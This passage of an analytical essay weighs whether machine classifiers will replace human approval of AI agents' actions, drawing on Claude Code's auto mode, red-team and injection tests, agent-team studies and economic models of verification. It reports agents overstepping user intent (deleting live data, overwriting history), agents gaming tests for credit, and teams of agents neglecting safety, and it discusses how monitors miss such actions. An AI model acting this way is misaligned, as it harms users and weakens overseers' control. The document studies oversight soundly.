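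They accept that markets sometimes fail to punish carelessness. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies cut safety to compete, because other people bore much of the cost. Social media is their modern example. Researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do, and companies have had less reason to be careful. When a self-driving car crashes, by contrast, people can usually tell whose fault it was, and the maker's reputation suffers at once.

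Under the threshold rule, a firm drops a human check sooner when mistakes are hard to trace, because its own loss from them is smaller. The commercial argument is therefore fairly convincing for mistaken payments or deleted databases, where the victim soon notices, but much less convincing for a slightly worse hiring decision or a subtle flaw in a report. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill such gaps by making firms bear the costs.

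They also leave military AI out of their analysis. An interviewer on the podcast Capitalisn't, in *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, asked Narayanan whether competition with China might weaken the usual restraints on deployment, and he replied that this was "absolutely something to worry about".

### The view as an S-curve

The view implies that machines' share of checks starts to rise late in consequential fields, rises slowly and levels off well below 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures for human checks, but Narayanan expects the barriers to AI's economic effects to fall over "a couple of decades", which suggests a takeover time of around 20 years.

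Suppose the machine share in some consequential task is 5% in 2026 and its ceiling is 60%. If the takeover time were 20 years, the share would be 7% in 2028, 27% in 2036 and 53% in 2046. If the takeover time were three years, the share would already be 38% in 2028. The starting share and ceiling are invented, but the comparison shows that two years could be enough to tell a slow change from a fast one that had already begun.

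The low ceiling on the machine share applies to consequential decisions. Machines could make close to 100% of routine ones, such as whether an agent may run a harmless command, without contradicting this view.

### Objections and replies

One objection to this view is that a supplier can release a machine check to millions of users overnight, whereas electrification required rebuilding factories. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that having access to a capability is different from using it. They note in their guide that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey of US doctors in which a majority used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% a year earlier. They concede that instant deployment has probably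 made diffusion slightly faster.

The ChatGPT example can also support the case for faster replacement. People who hold this view report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI introduced a feature that switched models automatically. The supplier changed the default, so users didn't have to change their habits. Many human checks in software are also defaults that a supplier can change, as Anthropic's switch to automatic review in Claude Code showed. The case for slow change is stronger for checks that are part of an institution, such as a doctor's signature or a second reading of a scan, where removing the check means changing who is responsible.

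Other critics point to how quickly AI has improved. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that its effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest. By June 2026 they were calling adoption in that profession "exceptionally rapid". They deny that this damages their thesis. They say the thesis would hold however fast AI methods improved, because the limits lie in products, organisations and institutions.

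In his keynote, Narayanan reported his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gives consistent results, handles small changes in its environment, detects its own failures and fails in ways that people can repair. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeded on the same 70% of tasks, a firm could stop checking those, but if its failures were unpredictable, a person would have to check every task. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running without a person.

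This is probably the best evidence for keeping human checks, but it concerns the agents alone. A second model that caught most of their mistakes could make the system reliable enough for a firm to remove the human checker, even if the agents themselves improved slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also treat software engineering as a test of their view, because it has few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), they divide the job into deciding what to build, building it and delivering the result. AI reduces the work of building, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the total. Delivery includes understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it, and they argue that better models alone won't automate that. They conclude that the evidence is sufficient to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches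 some level of capability. But a company could keep all its engineers and still release most of its code without any of them reading it.

The most important objection for oversight roles is that AI could do the controlling too. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, knows of no reason why AI can't learn any given human task, "including manage other AIs". Developers could pay people to record themselves doing the work and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of this, since their list of control techniques includes language models that judge whether an action is safe and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

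People who hold this view doubt that machines will take over the part of checking that requires judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks where software can verify success and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. People will still have to make the hardest checks if the gap persists, but if it closes, controlling AI might be a large part of human work for only a few years.

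It could close quickly if AI systems began to improve themselves. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, considers self-improvement central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it wouldn't remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials. But they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems do achieve self-improvement.

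### What would count against the view by 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor make few dated predictions. When asked what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They describe their core claim as a causal framework, and even as "almost tautological" to those who share it, which makes it hard to refute as a whole. Its implications for human checks are easier to test. Any of these observations by the end of 2028 would count against them:

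- In several consequential tasks, such as reading scans or approving loans, the machine share rises from under 10% to more than a third within two years. The 2025 essay itself names the adoption rate as a key metric and says that its authors had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation.
- People spend fewer hours supervising and auditing agents while firms use agents much more. This would contradict the prediction about control work even if the machine share in consequential tasks stayed low.
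- Firms routinely let general-purpose agents make high-stakes decisions unattended, with no more accidents than firms that keep a person involved.
- Firms that drop human checks gain customers and keep them after serious, public mistakes. The commercial argument would then be wrong, although institutions could still slow the change.

More capable models, more people using agents, and the removal of approval prompts for routine commands wouldn't count against this view. A low machine share of checks in 2028 would do little to confirm it, because a fast change that starts late also looks slow at first, as the spread of hybrid corn did in Iowa.

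## The view that machine checks will soon replace human ones for good reason

Several companies that build agents expect machine checks to take over much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and think agents will be safer as a result. They argue that when software asks for approval dozens of times a day, and nearly all the requests are harmless, people get used to approving them and then approve the rare dangerous one too. A second model can read every command, doesn't get tired, and costs far less than a person's time. If it also catches more dangerous commands than people do, organisations no longer have to trade safety for speed. In the threshold rule, the number of extra mistakes from the machine check would then be negative, so a firm should switch however much a mistake would cost it.

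OpenAI has made this switch available in Codex. Anthropic's Claude Code is a better test of the argument because Anthropic measured how well people and a machine checked the same commands.

### From approving every command to auto mode

Until March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every file edit and shell command unless users changed their settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. They could turn off all the prompts, but then nothing checked the agent's commands. Anthropic released auto mode that month as a research preview, intending it as an option between these two.

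In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%.

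The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. In one case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent from granting full administrative control of the account. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach, but the approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

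Auto mode went from an option to the default within five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March | Anthropic offers auto mode as an option, first on its Team plan |
| August 14 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By September 28 | A new version of Claude Code starts in auto mode on any plan |
| Late October | Auto mode starts to become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

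Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review it. By late September, auto mode was the general default in version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms this for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Administrators can still set a different default or disable auto mode.

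### What people and the classifier caught

Before the August change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

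Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the classifier alone. People stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. So keeping the human check alongside the classifier would have added very little, at least with people paying this much attention.

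Anthropic's data from ordinary use suggest that people are more critical of plans than of individual actions. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, reports that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People often reject a plan just because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. It does suggest that human attention is more useful for judging plans than for approving commands.

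The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

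Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then looked for attacks the classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the first set, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate for ordinary commands could be quite different.

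### Users had already relaxed their checks

Claude Code's users were giving up approval prompts long before Anthropic changed the default. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the February study described earlier, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose gradually with experience, from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic notes that new users approved actions by hand partly because this was the default, and that experienced users may have interrupted the agent more often partly because they gave it harder tasks.

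Anthropic found that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Of these rules, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% had used bypass mode, which turns off the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

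Without auto mode, these users would often have had no check at all. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules that let commands run unchecked, so the classifier now checks those commands. Machine share doesn't change when a user moves from bypass mode to auto mode, even though oversight increases. It rises only when auto mode replaces approvals that people were still giving. An increase in machine share could therefore come with more or less checking overall, depending on how many users had already turned off their prompts.

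### How far the evidence supports the case

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when people leave it running longer. The company says firms using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, which is a commercial reason to prefer auto mode whatever its effect on safety. Outside companies ran some of the tests, but Anthropic commissioned the work and chose how to present it.

One of those tests provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and none of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode or other added safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

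The study of paid testers is more informative, but its setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They also knew less about the code than its owner would, so they may have found it harder to spot a command that was out of place. People would probably do better on their own live systems, though the 97% approval rate gives some reason to doubt they would do much better.

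The comparison of real sessions is weaker still, because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each produce 10 harmful sessions in every 10,000. If the safety system flags 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. Those are the rates Anthropic reported, but in this example auto mode is no safer. One can't tell how much of the difference is real without knowing how many sessions of each kind the system flagged. Most auto mode users had also chosen it themselves at that stage, and may have given the agent different work.

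In an earlier test, the classifier Anthropic described in March missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepted that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

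Whether careful human review is worth its cost depends on how much damage a dangerous action would do. Suppose a careful reviewer would miss 5% of dangerous actions and the classifier misses 17%, and that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The classifier then lets through about one more dangerous action per 83,000 actions than the reviewer would. If a careful check takes ten seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, it costs about 17 cents. By the threshold rule, careful review is worth that cost only if a dangerous action would do more than about $14,000 of damage. This fits Anthropic's advice to use auto mode for most work but to review high-stakes changes to live systems in person.

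Human checks also do more than catch dangerous commands. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A person who approves each command may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, even if every command is safe. People can still interrupt in auto mode, but only if they are watching, which auto mode is meant to make unnecessary.

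Even with these objections, the case for approval prompts as most people use them is weak. People stop only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, and they would still stop fewer than half if they were three times as good on their own projects. The evidence for replacing routine approvals is therefore fairly strong. It is much weaker for replacing careful reviewers or checks that judge the quality of the work.

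### When agents are responsible for checking the whole

A study of agent teams shows how machines can fail at this broader kind of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

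With every model, the sepsis program caught a smaller share of cases when a team built it than when a single agent did, but the size of the gap varied greatly. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task, or when working alone, would therefore have been a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

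The researchers found that agents in teams tested the finished program less often, were less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams in the sepsis task, but less of it in the recommender task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent did its own part and left the safety of the whole program to others.

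Adding machine checks didn't reliably bring teams back to the level of a single agent. In some versions, a reviewing agent had to approve each programmer's work, and in others the reviewers were also told to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked better to put one agent in charge of overall safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

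Auto mode resembles both the failed and the successful arrangements in some ways. Its classifier has one clear job and the power to block actions, so responsibility for that job isn't spread among several agents. But it judges one action at a time, and agents could run only safe commands and still write a program that sends sepsis patients home. A firm that removes both command approval and the final human review would need some other check on the finished product.

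The study compared teams with single agents rather than with human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. It also covered only Claude models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a machine check that works well on commands will work equally well on everything else people check.

### What a change of default does to an S-curve

As Vonk points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), a default also applies to everyone who has never thought about the question. Changing it can therefore speed up adoption even if few users change their minds.

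If the share of users with an allow-rule was about 50% and rising by one percentage point a week, as the June figures suggest, its log-odds were rising by about 2.1 a year. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that implies a takeover time of about two years.

Suppose the machine share for shell commands was on the same curve. It would have risen from 50% in June to about 59% in mid-August. If the new default then moved 80% of the remaining commands to machine checks, the share would have jumped to about 92%. At the old rate, this would have taken about another year. Someone who had only the readings before and after the jump would calculate a takeover time of less than four months, and might wrongly expect other tasks to change as fast.

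So the jump shows how many people the supplier could reach and how few of them objected, but not how quickly users were changing their minds. The number who switch back to manual approval in the following months would be a better measure of their preferences. If few do, the old prompts may have lasted mainly because they were the default, whereas a large number would mean that the ceiling for machine checks is lower than the first jump suggests.

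A supplier can also reverse the change. After a serious accident, Anthropic could restore approval prompts for most users in a single update, and the machine share would fall as suddenly as it rose. Restoring a check that depended on trained reviewers would be harder if they had moved to other jobs.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its capability. Data from Claude Code support this distinction. Anthropic found that the longest stretches the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, and Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, a new default setting can quickly raise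 the share of checks done by machines, even without a better model.

### How fast the models are improving

Better models should nevertheless help machine checks spread to harder tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

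As tasks get longer, approving every action takes more of a person's time and so costs more. In the sessions Anthropic studied, a single instruction to Claude Code already led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Someone who has to approve each step of a task that would take a human 27 hours can't easily do anything else while the agent works. Machine checks also cost more as the number of actions grows, but they start from a much lower cost.

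The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

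Test results may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A firm that removed human checks because of benchmark scores could therefore be relying on agents that are much less capable in its own work than the scores suggest.

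METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a kind of checking. Whether a command would delete a database is a narrower question than whether an argument is sound or a plan is sensible. If models keep improving faster on narrow questions, machines could approve nearly all commands within a few years while people still review most plans.

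## The view that competition will remove checks that are still needed

Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that a machine check catches more than an inattentive person does. A more pessimistic group also expects machine checks to spread quickly, but thinks firms will drop human checks before there is an adequate replacement, because people outside those firms bear much of the harm from mistakes.

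Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a detailed economic case for this view in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). They argue that the main limit on economic growth will shift from what agents can do to how much of their work people can check.

### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs to verify the result. In simplified form:

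cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is for a machine, K is the amount of computing power and reusable knowledge, w is the wage, t is the time until a mistake shows up, and S is the reviewer's experience. Some coding errors show up in milliseconds, when the program fails to compile, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Waiting adds to the cost because someone has to answer for the result until then. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced reviewer can often foresee a problem.

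An agent takes over a task once it costs less than a human worker. A person can affordably check the result only if the check fits within the firm's budget. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones. In this invented example, a person would charge $50 for any of the tasks, and the firm will spend up to $20 on a check:

| Task | Cost for an agent to do it | Cost for a person to check it | Zone |
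| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a failing software test | $1 | $5 | Safe industrial: agents do it and people can check it |
| Choose a start-up to invest in | $3 | $400 | Runaway risk: agents do it and checking costs too much |
| Reconstruct lost accounts | $300 | $12 | Human artisan: people do it and can check it |
| Set a company's ten-year strategy | $400 | $2,000 | Pure tacit: people do it and checking costs too much |

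If the cost to automate falls tenfold, agents can do all four tasks for less than $50, but people can still afford to check only two. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. Here it grows from zero to 50 percentage points. The gap can understate the danger, since it was zero even when an agent was already choosing start-ups unchecked. Catalini and colleagues therefore treat the tasks in the runaway risk zone as the actual source of danger.

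In this example, the verifiable share, meaning the share of tasks that agents can do and people can afford to check, rises from 25% to 50% as automation gets cheaper. It would shrink only if checking became more expensive. If reviewers' experience halved, the cost of every check would double, the reconstructed accounts would cost $24 to check, and the verifiable share would fall back to 25%.

Catalini and colleagues derive the widening gap mathematically, but they assume computing power grows without limit while human experience doesn't. They haven't measured either cost curve. They also count any check that software can perform, such as an automated test, as part of doing the work. Verification then means only what still needs human judgement, so human time limits it partly by definition. The model gives a reason to expect that remaining part to grow slowly, but no estimate of its size.

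### When a firm drops a check

The threshold rule counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose a human check costs $30 and prevents one mistake in every 1,000 decisions. Each mistake does $80,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $20,000.

| | Per decision |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of the check | $30 |
| Expected loss to the firm without it | $20 |
| Expected loss to everyone without it | $80 |

The firm saves $10 per decision by dropping the check, and everyone else loses $60. Over 100,000 decisions, the firm gains $1 million and others lose $6 million. The firm would keep the check only if it had to pay more than 37.5% of the damage.

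Catalini and colleagues derive this result in a more general form. In their model, a firm sets its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus its own share of the harm from unchecked work. The budget rises when the firm bears more of the harm or uses more agents, since more agents give it more to lose. It falls when the agents become more reliable. Growth in the use of agents therefore gives firms some reason to check more carefully.

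Competition puts pressure on careful firms to drop checks. If a rival drops the check and cuts its price by $10, a firm that makes $5 profit per decision can't match that price and keep checking. Customers might pay extra for checked work, but only if they can recognise it. Catalini and colleagues argue that when they can't, cheap, unchecked work drives out the rest, as in a used-car market where buyers can't spot the bad cars. Where failures are costly to the supplier, they instead expect companies to compete to guarantee their agents' results, which would give an advantage to those that can check cheaply.

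### Why human review may not last

A firm that wants to keep its reviewers may find it harder over time. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation reduces the supply of experienced people, because they learned to judge work by doing it. In their simplified model, experience settles at

S = (time spent doing the work + time spent on simulated practice) / d

where d is the rate at which experience is lost. Suppose people gain 8 units a year from work and 2 from practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. Experience then settles at 100. If automation cuts the gain from work to 3, it eventually falls to 50, and checks cost twice as much. To prevent this, practice would have to rise from 2 units to 7.

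With these numbers, experience would fall slowly, to about 80 after five years and 68 after ten. If machine checks spread within a few years, most human checks would be gone before the shortage of reviewers became serious. The shortage would matter more to a firm that later wanted to bring back human checks.

Some data support this argument. Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others that measured a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were mostly in jobs where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it. But these figures cover only employment, and nobody yet knows whether the loss of junior workers will lead to worse review in ten years. The theory is also unsettled on how experience affects the cost of a check. In the main model, wages are fixed and less experience makes checks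 more expensive. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, and by its formula a less experienced reviewer would be cheaper per check.

Experts may also train their own replacements. When a lawyer corrects an agent's contract or a programmer rejects its code, the correction can become training data. An expert who refuses to help gains little, because a competitor can sell the same knowledge. Catalini and colleagues assume that each hour of checking contributes the same amount to this training, but they don't estimate how much. If the training works well, machines would learn to check the work properly, and losing human checks would do less harm. The process is dangerous mainly if machines learn what experts usually decide but not how they recognise unusual cases.

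Firms could respond by using AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues worry that an agent and its checker will share errors, especially if they have the same design or were trained on the same data. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one decision out of 100. A checker that misses 10% of mistakes lets through one mistake per 1,000 decisions. If it misses 60% of this agent's mistakes because it tends to make the same errors, it lets through six. A firm that tested the checker on mistakes invented by people might measure the 10% rate and not discover the higher one.

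Catalini and colleagues assume the size of this effect without data. They multiply the rate at which agents drift away from what people want by a penalty "much greater than 1" whenever AI does the checking. Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in the paid test, while an earlier version missed 17% of real cases of overstepping. Shared errors would make the miss rate higher on real cases, but so could chance or the different kinds of command in the two tests.

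### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. That dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. In the US, about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI did most of that work, this incentive would be much weaker, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

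Some human checks exist only because institutions depend on people to carry out their decisions. A soldier can refuse an order, and an official can decline to apply a rule where it would be cruel. Governments can't function without such people, so they have to take their views into account. A bank that replaces its loan officers with agents also loses employees who might have objected to an unfair lending policy. An estimate of how many bad loans the officers caught would not include this loss.

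Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more control to AI. Governments would face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would weaken human review before AI was ready to take over. Some remedies could make things worse. For example, taxing AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs would make people more dependent on a government that relied less on them.

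This argument is based on history and incentives, with no measurements of how fast states are becoming less dependent on their citizens. Its best precedent is the "rentier state", which is largely funded by revenue from sources such as oil and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so established institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxpayers. The argument also holds only if AI replaces people across most of the economy. A country would need its citizens much less if AI replaced most of its officials, soldiers and judges, but removing approval prompts from coding agents hardly affects that need.

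### Why owners might not check too little

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) questions whether firms left to themselves would buy too little verification. It models an economy in which AI agents value both their firm's profit and a score that the owner doesn't care about. For example, a coding agent might use computing capacity to pass a test without producing software that works. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "diversion".

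Owners can pay for verification, which makes the score less attractive to the agent:

weight on the score = original weight × e^(−s)

Here s is the intensity of verification, and its cost rises with s². At s = 0.7, the agent gives the score about half as much weight as it would without verification. Pinter's example is hidden tests, which make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that only appears to work. Verification in this model therefore changes what an agent gains from cheating, whereas a human check usually stops a particular action.

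If one firm verifies more, its agents do more useful work. If all firms verify more, they compete for a fixed number of workers to complement that work, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so agents shift some effort back to raising their scores, and each owner gets less from verification than expected. If this diversion of effort harmed nobody outside the firm, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less.

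The result can change when all firms share a risk. Pinter assumes that an economy-wide loss becomes more likely as total diversion rises, for example because agents attack other companies' systems or a failure spreads through shared infrastructure. Each owner is too small to affect this risk and so ignores it when deciding how much to verify. A lower risk would also make profits safer, which would encourage agents everywhere to do more useful work.

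Owners verify too little if the benefits they ignore are larger than the wage effect. In Pinter's numerical example, there is about a 4% chance of a loss that halves everyone's income. His formulas imply that these benefits are then about four times as large as the wage effect, so firms verify too little. If the chance were about 1%, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

Pinter has a firmer result about how firms divide their spending. Starting from the mix that owners would choose, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, provided that:

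- agents are diverting some capacity, and diversion raises the common risk
- firms make the change together, without increasing their total spending
- the feedback is limited, so that extra diversion doesn't raise the risk enough to cause an even larger increase in diversion.

In the example, firms install 1.196 units of AI capacity, and agents divert 0.443 of them. If firms raise s from 0.812 to 0.822, they can free the resources for this by installing about 0.0054 fewer units. Diversion falls by about 0.0055 units, so useful capacity rises very slightly despite the lower total. People produce at least as much as before and face a smaller risk of a common loss.

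This supports part of the pessimistic view, because it implies that firms spend too much on AI relative to verification, even when their spending on verification alone isn't too low. It also shows that harm to others matters more than competition alone. Without the common risk, Pinter's competing firms would verify slightly too much. But he leaves out the harm a firm's mistakes do to its customers, which is what makes the firm in the $30 example drop its check.

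Pinter derives these results from a simplified economy and has no data on how firms spend. To gauge scale, he asked four AI models for plausible values for a hypothetical group of software firms, using a version of his model without verification. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert about 1 to 7% of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3% yearly chance of a common loss. These figures rest on AI estimates, not measurements, and some of the more pessimistic scenarios implied far larger risks.

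### A fast rise to a ceiling set by private cost

On an S-curve, this view means a high speed and a high ceiling. The machine share rises until human checks remain only where they are worth their cost to the firm. The best ceiling for society would also count the harm to everyone else. Suppose again that a check costs $30 and the firm pays a quarter of any damage:

| Share of decisions | Expected loss to everyone without the check | Expected loss to the firm | Firm keeps the check? | Worth keeping? |
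| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $10 | $2.50 | No | No |
| 30% | $60 | $15 | No | Yes |
| 20% | $100 | $25 | No | Yes |
| 10% | $400 | $100 | Yes | Yes |

The machine share would level off at 90%, although 40% would be best for everyone. If it started at 5% and had a takeover time of three years, it would pass 40% after about 21 months and reach 86% after four years. The curve would give no sign at 40% that firms had begun to remove checks that were still needed.

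Better machine checks would reduce the expected losses and raise both ceilings. If the losses in the table fell by three quarters, the best ceiling would rise from 40% to 90%, and removing most of the human checks would no longer be a mistake. The pessimists therefore disagree with companies such as Anthropic partly about timing. The companies think machine checks are already good enough for most of the decisions these checks are taking over, while the pessimists expect firms to move on to harder decisions before machine checks are good enough for those.

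## The view that people will stay in place but stop checking

A fourth view is that organisations will keep many human checks, but the people making them will catch fewer and fewer mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for this view in detail in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge needed to oversee it. They review earlier research and propose remedies, but report no new experiment.

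Anthropic responded to inattentive approvals by handing them to a classifier. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the reviewer's job instead.

### The irony of automation

The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Automating routine work leaves people responsible for the rare, difficult cases but takes away the practice that prepared them to handle those. For example, a loan officer learns what an ordinary application looks like by assessing every one. If the officer starts only approving an agent's assessments, they may gradually lose that sense, yet they still have to spot the rare assessment that is badly wrong.

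Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this problem worse. An agent produces plans, commands and messages faster than its user can read them, and the user is usually busy with something else. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signals such as user approval, and tired users tend to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, so training could favour output that is easy to approve and hard to scrutinise. This loop is still a hypothesis, but there is direct evidence on several other ways that checking can weaken.

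### Over-trust

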